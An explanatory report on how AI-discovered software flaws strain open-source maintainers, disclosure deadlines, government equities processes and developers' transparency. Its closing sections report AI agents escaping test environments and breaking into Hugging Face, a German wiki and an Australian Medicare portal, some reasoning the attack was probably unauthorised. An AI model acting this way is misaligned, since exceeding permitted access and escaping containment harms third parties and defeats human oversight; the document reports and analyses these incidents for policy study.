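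The true share could be somewhat higher. The count may miss unannounced fixes, and Anthropic removed many duplicates from its November totals, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026), some of which may have been among the 1,596. Only a great many unannounced fixes and duplicates would bring the share close to the 97.7% that Project Zero once reported. The two programmes also differ in whom they report to. Most of Project Zero's reports went to vendors with paid security staff, whereas many open-source maintainers are volunteers.

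Maintainers are fixing more flaws per day than they did at first. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* describes a study by the security company Tuskira, which found that Anthropic reported about 25 flaws a day over the first nine weeks and maintainers fixed about 1.5. The dashboard's figures imply about 21 new reports and 3.2 repairs a day from 22 May to 2 November, with more reports if duplicates are added back. The number of reported flaws without a known fix still tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

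Maintainers answered most of the reports, but they lack the time to write, test and release repairs. In Tuskira's data, half of the acknowledgements came within about five hours. By November, maintainers had replied to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports.

### More reports, more fixes, more breakage

Maintainers are also flooded with poor AI-written reports. A model can write a convincing false report in seconds, and investigating it can take as long as investigating a true one. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl, ended its bug bounty in early 2026 for this reason. Closing a bounty removes the incentive to send worthless reports, but it also ends payments to careful researchers.

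The public catalogue shows the same growth. In June, Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* reported a forecast for the year by FIRST, an international association of security teams. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the count passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Some of the growth is due to record-keeping, because two organisations that issue CVEs had expanded their work and added old flaws to the catalogue.

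FIRST's researchers found that only a small and steady share of new CVEs needed urgent action, and expected teams that maintain live systems to have a stable workload. But the total number of new CVEs has more than doubled, so a steady share would mean more than twice as many urgent repairs. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said in November that the flood of AI-prompted fixes might have peaked. That would fit the idea that each generation of models can run out of flaws it is able to find, in which case the next generation could start another flood.

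Every fix then has to reach the machines that need it. Users take time to install updates, but Willis (2025) also describes an earlier delay, the "upstream patch gap", when the original project has a fix but the companies that build its code into their own products have not yet released theirs. One flaw in the image-processing library ImageMagick can affect at least 18 packages derived from it. Tuskira estimates that large organisations take three to five months to get a fix running after a flaw is privately reported.

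Part of that time goes on testing, because a change to how a program handles memory can alter its timing, and a stricter input check can reject data that used to work. Tuskira estimates that testing takes two to six weeks for ordinary packages and longer for regulated or embedded systems. In July Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in one monthly release, and Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to help install fixes. In mid-November, Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US aviation regulator and the National Security Agency all had outages within about a week. Hendrix and Faler think hurried patching may be to blame. The timing is suspicious, but it does not show what caused each outage.

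### Shorter deadlines

Project Zero and Anthropic responded by giving vendors less time. Project Zero now publishes each flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that the period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. The team's reasons include faster rediscovery, faster exploits and its own workload. It now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate over each one. It still makes exceptions for flaws already under attack, and occasionally for hardware.

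The vendors that Project Zero consulted feared that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws while they were still learning to work faster, and the gradual schedule partly meets this concern. They also warned that they might repair Project Zero's findings before more serious flaws reported with longer deadlines. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, they added that some vendors might stop trying altogether. That would be worse than the simple model assumes, since in that model a vendor that misses a deadline still repairs the flaw later. Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys thinks the vendors' objection is fair but says that "the alternative was letting attackers set the deadline". He is right if attackers often find the same flaws independently, but if they rarely do, publication will often tell them about flaws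 they would not have found for years.

Anthropic will shorten its deadlines sooner, for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows 30 days for high or critical flaws and 45 days for others. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If nobody replies within 15 days, Anthropic will try to bring in an outside coordinator. Coordinators may also be overloaded. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes doubts about whether CERT/CC, a coordination centre in the United States, can handle the number of reports AI could generate.

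Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether a flaw's deadline should depend on its severity. Project Zero uses one deadline for everything because, it argues, severity does not affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw. That is probably roughly true, but the best deadline also depends on how much harm attackers would do. In the simple model, a flaw that causes eight times the daily harm should have half the repair time, even if attackers are no more likely to find it. A better reason for Project Zero's single deadline is that it reports only serious flaws. Anthropic reports flaws of every severity, so it makes sense for its deadlines to vary.

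Critics worry most about the people who do the repairs. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, warned that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". Anthropic has said that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks on average to fix, well within a 30-day deadline, but that average can include only completed repairs. When Anthropic gave the figure, maintainers had fixed only 14% of the serious flaws it had reported, and the slowest cases were still open.

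A deadline also has little effect if the finder does not enforce it. In June VulnCheck noticed that Anthropic's dashboard still showed 27 published findings, the same number as at its launch nearly three weeks earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that in November Anthropic gave maintainers 30 more days for serious flaws that had already passed the 90-day limit. *AI 找漏洞太快*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the company will start publishing those still unfixed from 1 January 2027. Judging by the dashboard, at least 900 or so flaws of all severities were overdue on 2 November, unless many of them were duplicates or had hidden fixes. Publishing even the serious ones together would make Anthropic's threat to publish credible, but it would also give attackers many flaws in code whose maintainers have already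 shown that they can't keep up.

Outsiders can at least check how long Anthropic holds a flaw. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, the company publishes a dated hash, a string of characters computed from the full report. Nobody can work out the report from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the report, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed. The list had 7,349 entries on 2 November.

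### Sending fewer reports, or better ones

Finders can also limit how many reports they send at once. Anthropic's policy is to agree a pace with any project for which it has many findings. Suppose a finder has found 60 flaws in a project that can fix five a month. If it reports all 60 with a 30-day deadline, the project fixes five in time and the finder publishes 55 unfixed. If it sends five a month, the project fixes all 60 within a year, but most wait for months. If attackers would need ten years on average to find each flaw, they would find about three of the 60 before the project fixes them. If they search eight times faster, they would find about 20.

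Pacing therefore does much better than strict publication as long as the project cannot work any faster, and it does better still when the finder reports the worst flaws first. It also lets maintainers plan their work. But users go on running code that somebody knows is faulty, and the finder accumulates unreported flaws that would be valuable to a thief. Because a deadline normally starts with the report, a finder that delays its reports can also keep flaws secret indefinitely without breaking its own rules. Counting the time from discovery, and publishing it, would reveal such delays. Anthropic's dated hashes come close to doing this.

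A report that includes a tested fix deals with the shortage directly. Anthropic attaches a proposed repair when its tools produce one and offers to work on it with the maintainer. In the simple model, if this cut the cost of a repair to an eighth, the vendor would meet any deadline down to 14 days. Even with rediscovery eight times faster, the best deadline would be about three weeks, so a 30-day limit would no longer be too strict. In practice the saving may be much smaller, because the maintainer still has to understand the change, check that it breaks nothing else and look after it for years. A fix that merely hides the symptom can also leave the flaw in place, and people who accept a model's repair without reading it expose everyone who uses the program to that risk.

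Companies can fix flaws faster in code they own because they don't have to go through volunteers. Anthropic says this is a large part of why customers of its scanning product fixed flaws faster than open-source projects did. Automated repair thus helps firms with engineers and good tests first. It could hurt firms without good tests, since a faulty update that installs itself can stop many machines at once. Releasing an update to a few machines first reduces that danger but leaves the others exposed a little longer.

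Paid checking protects maintainers from false alarms. Anthropic hires six security firms to reproduce each finding and write the report, and by November they had confirmed 94% of the findings they examined. That percentage includes flaws already reported and flaws the maintainer is unlikely to fix, so the share of useful reports is lower. The firms had reviewed only 6,376 of 37,966 candidates, and Anthropic says human review limits how fast it can report. Well-staffed projects may prefer to get unchecked findings immediately, and some have asked for them. For a single volunteer, the check is worth the wait, because he or she would otherwise have to do it unpaid.

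### Should a fix be quiet?

Some maintainers fix a flaw without saying that the change concerns security. This used to give users a chance to update before attackers noticed, and it still helps people whose software updates itself. But a model can read every change to a popular program and pick out the ones that look like security fixes. Many organisations begin serious work on a flaw only when a public notice appears or their scanning software flags it. A quiet fix therefore leaves them uninformed while the most capable attackers may already understand the flaw.

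A notice announcing a fix can name the affected versions and the severity while leaving out the technical details. Anthropic now waits 45 days after a fix before giving those details, and will generally wait 30 in future. Project Zero has stopped waiting, because it believes that attackers can learn what they need from the fix and that the delay gives users a false sense of secrecy. Skilled attackers with good models probably can learn enough from the fix. Less skilled ones may still benefit from a clear explanation, though it will help them less as public models improve.

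Details about a flaw also help defenders choose what to repair first. In an example with invented numbers, Tuskira describes a company that runs 1,200 copies of the web server nginx when one of nginx's features has a critical flaw. The company checks which copies use the feature, have the risky setting, face the internet and lack a protective filter, and finds that only three need emergency repair. It could not run those checks without knowing which feature and setting the flaw involves. An early notice that gave this information without a working exploit would help an organisation that cannot install every update at once.

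## When do governments keep software flaws secret, and does AI change the case for it?

A government that finds a flaw in somebody else's software can report it, publish it, or keep it secret and use it. Spies use secret flaws to read foreign officials' messages, police use them to open suspects' phones, and armed forces use them for sabotage, as America and Israel did with Stuxnet. If the vendor learns of the flaw and fixes it, these uses stop working on each machine as it is updated. But the same software usually runs in the government's own country, so keeping the flaw secret leaves that country's hospitals and banks open to anyone else who finds it.

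The US National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence abroad, reportedly used one Windows flaw for more than five years. It told Microsoft about the flaw after thieves had taken its hacking tools, and Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. In April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's exploit for the flaw, EternalBlue, and in May the WannaCry malware used it to spread into British hospitals. If the NSA had told Microsoft earlier, the hospitals would have had years to install the fix instead of two months, though some would probably still not have installed it in time.

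### How the United States decides

In January 2014 President Obama made disclosure the default for newly found flaws. The rules for exceptions stayed largely secret until November 2017, when the Trump administration released a charter for the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. An "equity" is an agency's stake in the decision. The Washington Times (2017) linked the release to concern over the stolen tools. Under the charter (United States Government, 2017), all agencies must disclose a flaw unless they can show an overriding interest in using it for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

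An agency that learns of a new flaw, unknown to the public, sends it to a secretariat run by the NSA and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. Within one business day the secretariat alerts the other agencies, which have five business days to claim a stake and to agree or object. If they disagree, their specialists meet within seven business days to look for a consensus. If the specialists can't reach one, the Equities Review Board decides, by majority vote if necessary. The board meets monthly under a White House official and has members from ten bodies: the Departments of Defense, Justice, State, Treasury, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the CIA, the budget office and the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. If the decision is to disclose, the government tries to tell the vendor within seven business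 days. If the flaw is kept secret, the board reviews it every year.

The charter lists four sets of considerations. The defensive ones include how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a fix. The board weighs these against how useful the flaw is for operations, whether another method would work, and whether disclosure would expose intelligence sources. The other two sets cover relations with industry and with other countries.

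The main exception covers agreements with foreign governments or private companies that limit what the United States may disclose. An agency can therefore avoid review by buying the use of a tool without learning how it works. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party to open an iPhone used by one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California. The FBI then said it knew too little about the flaw to submit it for review.

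The secretariat must write an annual report with an unclassified summary, and since 2019 agencies have also been required to report to Congress, but the public has learned little from this. According to an unclassified page released in early 2025, the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, ten of which had first gone through the process in an earlier year. The page did not give the number kept secret. Fortune (2016) reported that the scholar Jason Healey, using interviews, public documents and budgets, estimated that the NSA held only dozens of flaws, whereas most of his audience had guessed hundreds.

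### Britain's version

Britain published its own rules a year after the American charter. GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) inside it said in their announcement that they do not disclose every flaw they find (GCHQ and NCSC, 2018). A technical panel considers each case first and can pass it to an Equity Board, which an NCSC official usually chairs, according to Tech Monitor. An oversight committee under the NCSC's chief executive hears the hardest cases. ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* reports that officials review each decision within twelve months. The test is whether keeping the flaw secret has a clear and overriding national security benefit, according to *The Equities Process*, a page by IPCO, the office that oversees Britain's surveillance powers. This resembles the American test.

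The two countries differ in who takes part. In America, departments that represent banks, trade and power supply have a vote. In Britain, the head of the NCSC, a defensive body, makes the final decision in most cases, but SecurityWeek points out that the NCSC belongs to GCHQ and that its head was also a GCHQ director. In *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, complained that nearly all the decision-makers came from the intelligence community. Britain does have an outside check that America lacks. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees the process and has done so by law since December 2022.

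According to Townsend, Britain's NCSC also says that it exempts flaws reported by outsiders from the equities process and will disclose them. Researchers can therefore report a flaw to the NCSC without worrying that GCHQ will keep it for itself.

### China's two-day rule

The American and British processes deal with flaws that the state has found or bought. Since 1 September 2021, China has required companies that supply software or network equipment there to report a flaw in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it. Nobody may publish details before the vendor has a fix, unless the vendor and the authorities have first assessed the case for doing so. Nobody may give unpublished details to organisations or people abroad, other than the product's vendor. The rules encourage but do not require independent researchers to report flaws to the ministry.

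The ministry has shown that it wants to hear about flaws early. In late 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, a logging tool built into a great deal of software, and told the volunteers who maintain it. Chinese media reported that the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry as well.

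It is harder to establish whether these reports reach Chinese spies. *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced the official channels. It found that the ministry shares the reports with China's national incident-response centre, whose partners include organisations tied to the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft noted in 2022 that Chinese state groups were using more zero-days and thought the rule, which had been in force for its first full year, was a likely reason.

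Cary and Del Rosso's work is good evidence that intelligence officers can see the reports, but not that they use them in attacks. Microsoft's inference rests on timing, and the rise could also reflect better detection or more investment in hacking. No public account appears to have traced a particular flaw from a company's report under the two-day rule to an attack. The rule could also help defence, since a ministry that learns of a flaw quickly can warn power stations and banks. But China has published nothing like an equities process, so outsiders cannot tell how officials choose between warning and attacking.

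### Who guards the list?

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products, but only those that attackers are already using. A manufacturer that learns of such an attack must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The reports go through one platform to a national response team and to the EU agency ENISA. Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents, on a similar timetable.

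About fifty security experts objected to the plan in a 2023 open letter. They warned that dozens of government bodies would have a running list of unrepaired flaws, which hackers could steal and intelligence agencies could use. The final law reduces this danger somewhat. The 72-hour notice only has to give a general description of the flaw and the exploit, and a national team can delay passing it on in exceptional cases. The list also includes only flaws that someone is already exploiting. But a thief could still learn where to look, and many more attackers might then use a flaw that one group had been exploiting quietly.

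The objection applies more strongly to Gold Eagle, a voluntary American clearinghouse that opened in July 2026. It collects flaws found by AI, removes duplicates and helps get the flaws fixed, so it has to hold some that attackers may not know about. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) quotes Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security, calling such a store "a juicy target for adversaries". She thinks hackers could get everything from one database instead of having to break into more than a thousand projects and companies.

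The store may be smaller than she fears. Dan Lorenc, who heads the security company Chainguard, expects most people to keep reporting to vendors and maintainers first and to use the clearinghouse only for flaws that need national coordination. The danger also exists wherever someone searches for flaws on a large scale. Anthropic's backlog of unreported findings, for example, might be more useful to a thief than the government's database.

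### How long does a secret last?

The case for keeping a flaw secret depends heavily on how soon somebody else will find it. The best-known estimate comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND. They studied more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had held between 2002 and 2016, and checked which of the flaws had since become public. They estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of a stockpile of flaws within a year.

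If a constant share q of secret flaws is rediscovered each year, the share of a stock still secret after t years is (1 − q)^t. At 5.7% a year, about 75% (0.943^5) would still be secret after five years. To keep a stock of 50 flaws, which would fit Healey's "dozens", an agency must replace 50 × q flaws each year.

| Yearly rediscovery | Still secret after five years | New flaws a year to keep 50 |
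|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (Ablon and Bogart) | 75% | 3 |
| 15% (Herr, Schneier and Morris, low) | 44% | 8 |
| 20% (Herr, Schneier and Morris, high) | 33% | 10 |
| 50% (hypothetical) | 3% | 25 |

The middle rows use *Taking Stock* (2017), in which Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,000 flaws in browsers, Android and a common encryption library. They counted how often two people had reported the same flaw and estimated that others rediscover 15 to 20% of flaws within a year. Much of the gap between this estimate and RAND's comes from the kinds of flaws each study examined. Many researchers were searching for flaws in the browsers and Android to earn bounties, while professionals had picked the RAND flaws to be useful and, presumably, hard to find.

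Both methods miss something. Ablon and Bogart could not count a rediscovery if, for example, a Russian agency found a flaw in the RAND stock and also kept it secret, although that is the kind an American official should fear. Their figure of 75% may also be too high, because they found that a quarter of the flaws had become public within about a year and a half, whereas a steady 5.7% a year would have exposed only 8%.

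These estimates predate current models, and no public study appears to have repeated them in 2026. Only the agencies know which flaws they hold, so outsiders have to rely on indirect signs, such as the growth in duplicate reports to Google and the overlap between what different models find. Xint, the team behind Copy Fail, says it reproduced two of Mythos Preview's discoveries and found 12 more zero-days in the same code. It made this claim in an opinion article, Federal News Network's *The AI arms race everyone’s ignoring* (2026). The article appeared after Anthropic had announced the discoveries, and a flaw is easier to find once you know it exists.

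The rate may also rise most for old flaws. When the programmer Niels Provos checked the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview had found, he discovered that he had written the faulty code himself. He told the Hindustan Times, in *AI Is Finding Bugs That Hackers Can Exploit. Get Ready for Bugmageddon*, that most hackers would not have looked there because they would have assumed that others already had. A flaw kept secret by an agency may have escaped discovery for the same reason, but a model that works through every file does not skip old code.

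So the yearly rate has probably risen, perhaps by a lot in popular open-source code, but 50% is only an illustration.

### Does AI weaken the case for secrecy?

A hypothetical example shows why the rediscovery rate matters. Suppose keeping a flaw secret yields intelligence worth $5 million a year. Half of the outsiders who might find the flaw are malicious, and one of those would do $50 million of damage at home before the vendor could respond. At a rediscovery rate of 5.7%, the expected damage is $1.4 million a year, so keeping the flaw secret pays. At 50%, it is $12.5 million, so the government should disclose. The expected damage equals the value of the intelligence at 20%, the top of Herr, Schneier and Morris's range.

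The damage estimate could be too low for flaws that are slow to repair. Mosk cites research showing that zero-days stay unrepaired for a median of 9 days after someone detects an attack using them, but a mean of 34, so a few take much longer to repair. Malicious hackers are also now using AI to find flaws. Federal News Network reports that Google said on 11 May it had high confidence that hackers had used a model to find a zero-day and write an exploit that got past two-factor authentication.

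Defenders of secrecy can answer that AI also makes flaws cheaper to replace. If a suitable new flaw used to cost $1 million, an agency that kept 50 in stock and lost 5.7% of them a year to rediscovery spent about $3 million a year on replacements. If the loss rate rises to 50% but a replacement costs $100,000, the agency spends $2.5 million a year. On this view, rediscovery is a nuisance but no longer a reason to stop keeping flaws secret.

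This is true of the agency's budget, but it weakens the argument for keeping any particular flaw secret. If the agency can get a comparable flaw for $100,000, secrecy saves it $100,000, not $5 million a year. The replacement was already in the software, so switching to it puts nobody in greater danger, while reporting the first flaw makes people safer. With the numbers above, the agency should then disclose any flaw that outsiders have more than a 0.4% chance of finding within a year. When flaws are cheap to find, the agency has more reason to search when a need arises, use what it finds for a short time and then report it.

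A replacement flaw may not be comparable to the one disclosed. A spy who used one flaw to get into a foreign network may not be able to switch to another, and the fix could show the target how the intruder got in. An agency facing a sudden crisis cannot wait for a search that might fail. Models also do worse against the best-protected targets, as Mythos Preview did when it looked for a remote attack on Linux. The supply of easily found flaws may also shrink as vendors use the same models to search their own code.

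These objections are sound, but they apply mainly to flaws that are hard for models to find, which outsiders are also less likely to rediscover. For flaws that models find easily, AI makes secrecy both riskier and less necessary. Agencies could test which kind they have by checking whether any widely available model finds the flaw in the code. Under the American charter, agencies already consider how likely others are to discover a flaw, and this test would replace part of the guesswork with a measurement. They would need to repeat it regularly, because next year's models may easily find a flaw that this year's miss.

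None of this guarantees that agencies will hold fewer flaws. An agency that kept 500 new flaws a year would hold about 1,000 even if outsiders rediscovered half of its stock annually. Thieves could also take the whole stock at once, and theft is how EternalBlue got out. The rediscovery rate does not include that risk.

### What agencies are doing with the models

In April 2026, two people told Axios that the NSA was using Mythos Preview (*Scoop*, 2026) while its parent department, the Department of Defense, was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security. Two days later, a second Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, had no access. So for a while the NSA, which has the strongest interest in using flaws, had a model that CISA, whose job is to get them repaired, lacked.

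Reports of how the NSA used Anthropic's Mythos model rest on anonymous officials. The agency seems to have started with its own systems. It then tried the model on Microsoft's software, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*. The officials did not say what the model had found or whether the NSA already knew of it. Both matter because flaws new to the agency should have gone into the equities process. The Next Web (2026) describes an exercise in which Mythos found flaws in classified American systems, which gives the NSA a good defensive reason to use it.

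There is less evidence on attack. In June the *Financial Times* reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working at the NSA to deploy Mythos for intelligence. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* took this to mean that the agency was already hacking with it. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* described the agency as exploring offensive use, and Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026), a summary of the same report, called any role in offensive missions unconfirmed. The published evidence better supports these two more cautious accounts.

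The government may soon get access to new AI models earlier. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government their strongest cyber models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The NSA's director decides which models qualify. With a 30-day lead, the government could search a lot of widely used software before its vendors could do so with the same model. The order does not mention the equities process.

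In *After the Flood*, Healey and Daniel (2026) argue that the surge of AI-found flaws requires changes to that process. Daniel was President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator and led the process in its early years. The charter defines a new flaw without regard to who or what found it, so flaws the NSA finds with Mythos are already covered in principle. The number of cases is a bigger problem. The government disclosed 39 flaws in a year, while a single company's search of open-source code led to about 5,000 reports in a few months. If the monthly board could settle 20 disputes at each meeting, 1,000 disputed flaws would take it more than four years, leaving users exposed in the meantime. If every AI-found flaw went straight to the vendor unless an agency objected within a few days, the board would have to consider only the few cases worth arguing about.

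Flaws that companies report to the government might also be kept secret. If a developer shares its findings with an agency under a confidentiality agreement, the charter's exception for such agreements could keep them out of review. Gold Eagle's reports go to vendors through a platform run for the coordination centre CERT/CC, but the order requires the Treasury to consult the NSA in setting up the clearinghouse and does not specify whether intelligence agencies may use what it collects. Adopting the NCSC's promise that every flaw reported to it will be disclosed would remove this concern. The NSA would lose little, since it can search for flaws itself, and companies and researchers would have a reason to report theirs.

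## What should developers reveal about dangerous capabilities and their own incidents?

Developers of cyber-capable models also have to decide how much to say about the models themselves. They usually know before anyone else what a new model can do and how its safeguards fail. They may also know that their own agents (models that carry out tasks by running programs and using the internet) have broken into someone else's systems.

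Information about a model's abilities helps anyone who has to prepare for them. A bank that hears that exploits have become easier to produce can start installing updates faster, before criminals have a similar model. Attackers and rival developers also learn that the ability exists and is worth pursuing, but they can't learn how to get it from a test score.

Safeguard failures are riskier to publish. Other developers can fix similar weaknesses, and customers can judge how far to trust the protection, but anyone can copy a working method until the developer blocks it. A developer can avoid most of that risk by fixing the weakness before describing it, or by publishing the success rate of attempts but not the method. With an open-weight model, the developer cannot fix copies already downloaded. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)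 tested one such model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In July 2026 the two bodies reported that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. Attackers could have found this out by trying the model, so publishing it helped them little, and it showed defenders that they should not rely on the safeguards.

After a break-in, the victim needs the details most, because it can use them to fix the vulnerability. Other users of the same software can then fix it too, but until they do, the details could help more attackers. Once the vulnerability is fixed, the people most likely to use the information against the developer are prosecutors, customers and competitors. This gives the developer a reason to keep quiet that has no benefit for public safety.

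### Checking claims about a model

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Carlini and colleagues withheld the details of over 99% of the flaws they had found, because nobody had repaired them yet. Readers got a few worked examples and had to trust the claim that there were thousands of other serious flaws. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that withholding the details made some of their claims hard to verify.

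As a partial remedy, the researchers published hashes of 15 flaw reports and exploits to prove that they already had them. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. But they concede in a footnote that a hash proves nothing about a file's contents, and that the file could be empty. Hashes of selected examples also can't support a claim about how many flaws the researchers found, because all 15 documents could be genuine even if most of the other findings were false.

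The claim about numbers was based on a sample of 198 reports. Reviewers hired by Anthropic agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. In the larger review that Anthropic published in May, reviewers upheld only 62% of the model's high and critical ratings. The two figures measure slightly different things, and the April sample may have made the model look more accurate because Anthropic sent the most severe findings to reviewers first. Even so, by publishing the larger review, Anthropic disclosed evidence that weakened the original claim.

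An outsider could choose a fairer sample. Suppose an independent body picked 100 entries at random from Anthropic's public list of hashes, read the matching reports in confidence and found 90 to be genuine. The true share for the whole list would probably be between 83% and 94%, and nobody would need to publish an unrepaired flaw. This check would not show whether Anthropic had left its weakest findings off the list.

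Outside evaluators can also test the models directly and run the same test on models from several developers. In AISI and CAISI's comparison, Kimi K3 achieved full code execution on none of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, while the most capable closed models averaged 20. The evaluators had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the gap reflects the models' ability rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

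But evaluators often depend on the developer for access and information. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, looked at METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. METR had tested an early version, and some of its published conclusions repeated what Anthropic had told it about the model's results. Mowshowitz suspects METR does not get to run many tests.

Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic judges for itself whether a model has crossed the company's danger thresholds. Anthropic maintained that Mythos 5.2 could not carry out cyber operations fully on its own, but he could not tell what result would have changed the company's mind. At release, Anthropic decided that the model did not meet a separate threshold for speeding up AI research. A day later, it updated its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, to say that it had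 met that threshold because of what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible because the threshold covers expected as well as observed progress. But someone who read only the safety document would have missed an important fact that Anthropic told investors.

### Are warnings of danger a form of marketing?

Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that some announcements about dangerous models amount to "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt", an old term for frightening customers into buying. They point out that developers need enormous sums to train models and carry a level of debt relative to income that few other industries would tolerate. No developer has a secure lead. By warning that a model is too dangerous to release, a developer also tells investors and governments that it is powerful, and restricting the model can make customers want it more. Organisations did lobby for places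 in Project Glasswing.

The main reply is that outsiders have confirmed much of what Anthropic claimed. AISI found that Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network, and Mosk found that firms with access disclosed about twice as many flaws as they otherwise would have. Warnings can also be expensive. A developer gives up sales while it restricts a model, and according to Woodward and Rogoyski, this kind of cyber ability reportedly led the US government to restrict Anthropic's models in June.

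This reply shows that the claims had substance, but not why Anthropic made them so prominently. A warning can be true and also good for business, so a developer's motive is a poor guide to whether to believe the warning. A more useful test is whether the developer also publishes results that count against its claims. Carlini and colleagues did so when they reported that Mythos Preview had failed to turn any of its Linux findings into a remote attack, and OpenAI did so when it cast doubt on GPT-6 Astra's perfect ExploitBench score.

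### Break-ins by developers' own agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could write exploits, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The agents escaped from the test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

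Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) blamed an autonomous AI system but did not say whose. OpenAI then asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data. On 19 July a security alert at OpenAI led its staff to the agents. The next day, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login credentials, learned that it had already done so, and realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. The public had known about the break-in for four days before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July.

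Two longer reports followed on 26 August, one from OpenAI and one from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research. METR and Redwood received about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, unusually generous access. But OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The earliest warning signs came before that week. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discloses that in late May one of its teams had seen agents reach the internet without permission, and that the leaders who handled a related problem in early July did not grasp how serious it was.

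Forlini also notes that OpenAI left out the instructions it gave the agents, which would help show who was at fault. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that talk of models "going rogue" shifts responsibility away from the people who switched off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. Their further claim that the models simply did what they were told goes too far, because the agents' task was to exploit the programs in the test, and in excerpts OpenAI published, some of them reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised. OpenAI did not intend the agents' behaviour, but it could have prevented the harm.

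Other incidents took much longer to come out.

| Incident | When it happened in 2026 | First public account |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, 16 July |
| Anthropic models at three organisations | From April | Anthropic, 30 July |
| OpenAI agents on a German wiki | Spring | Outside researchers, 4 September |
| Google incident | May | A press report, which Google confirmed in September |
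| OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Australia's prime minister, late September |

The Medicare case has the most detailed public timeline, because the Australian government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and messages on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes them. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes health statistics and retrieved some non-public files. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records. The company's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching billions of past training and test runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, at an address for security tips from the public.

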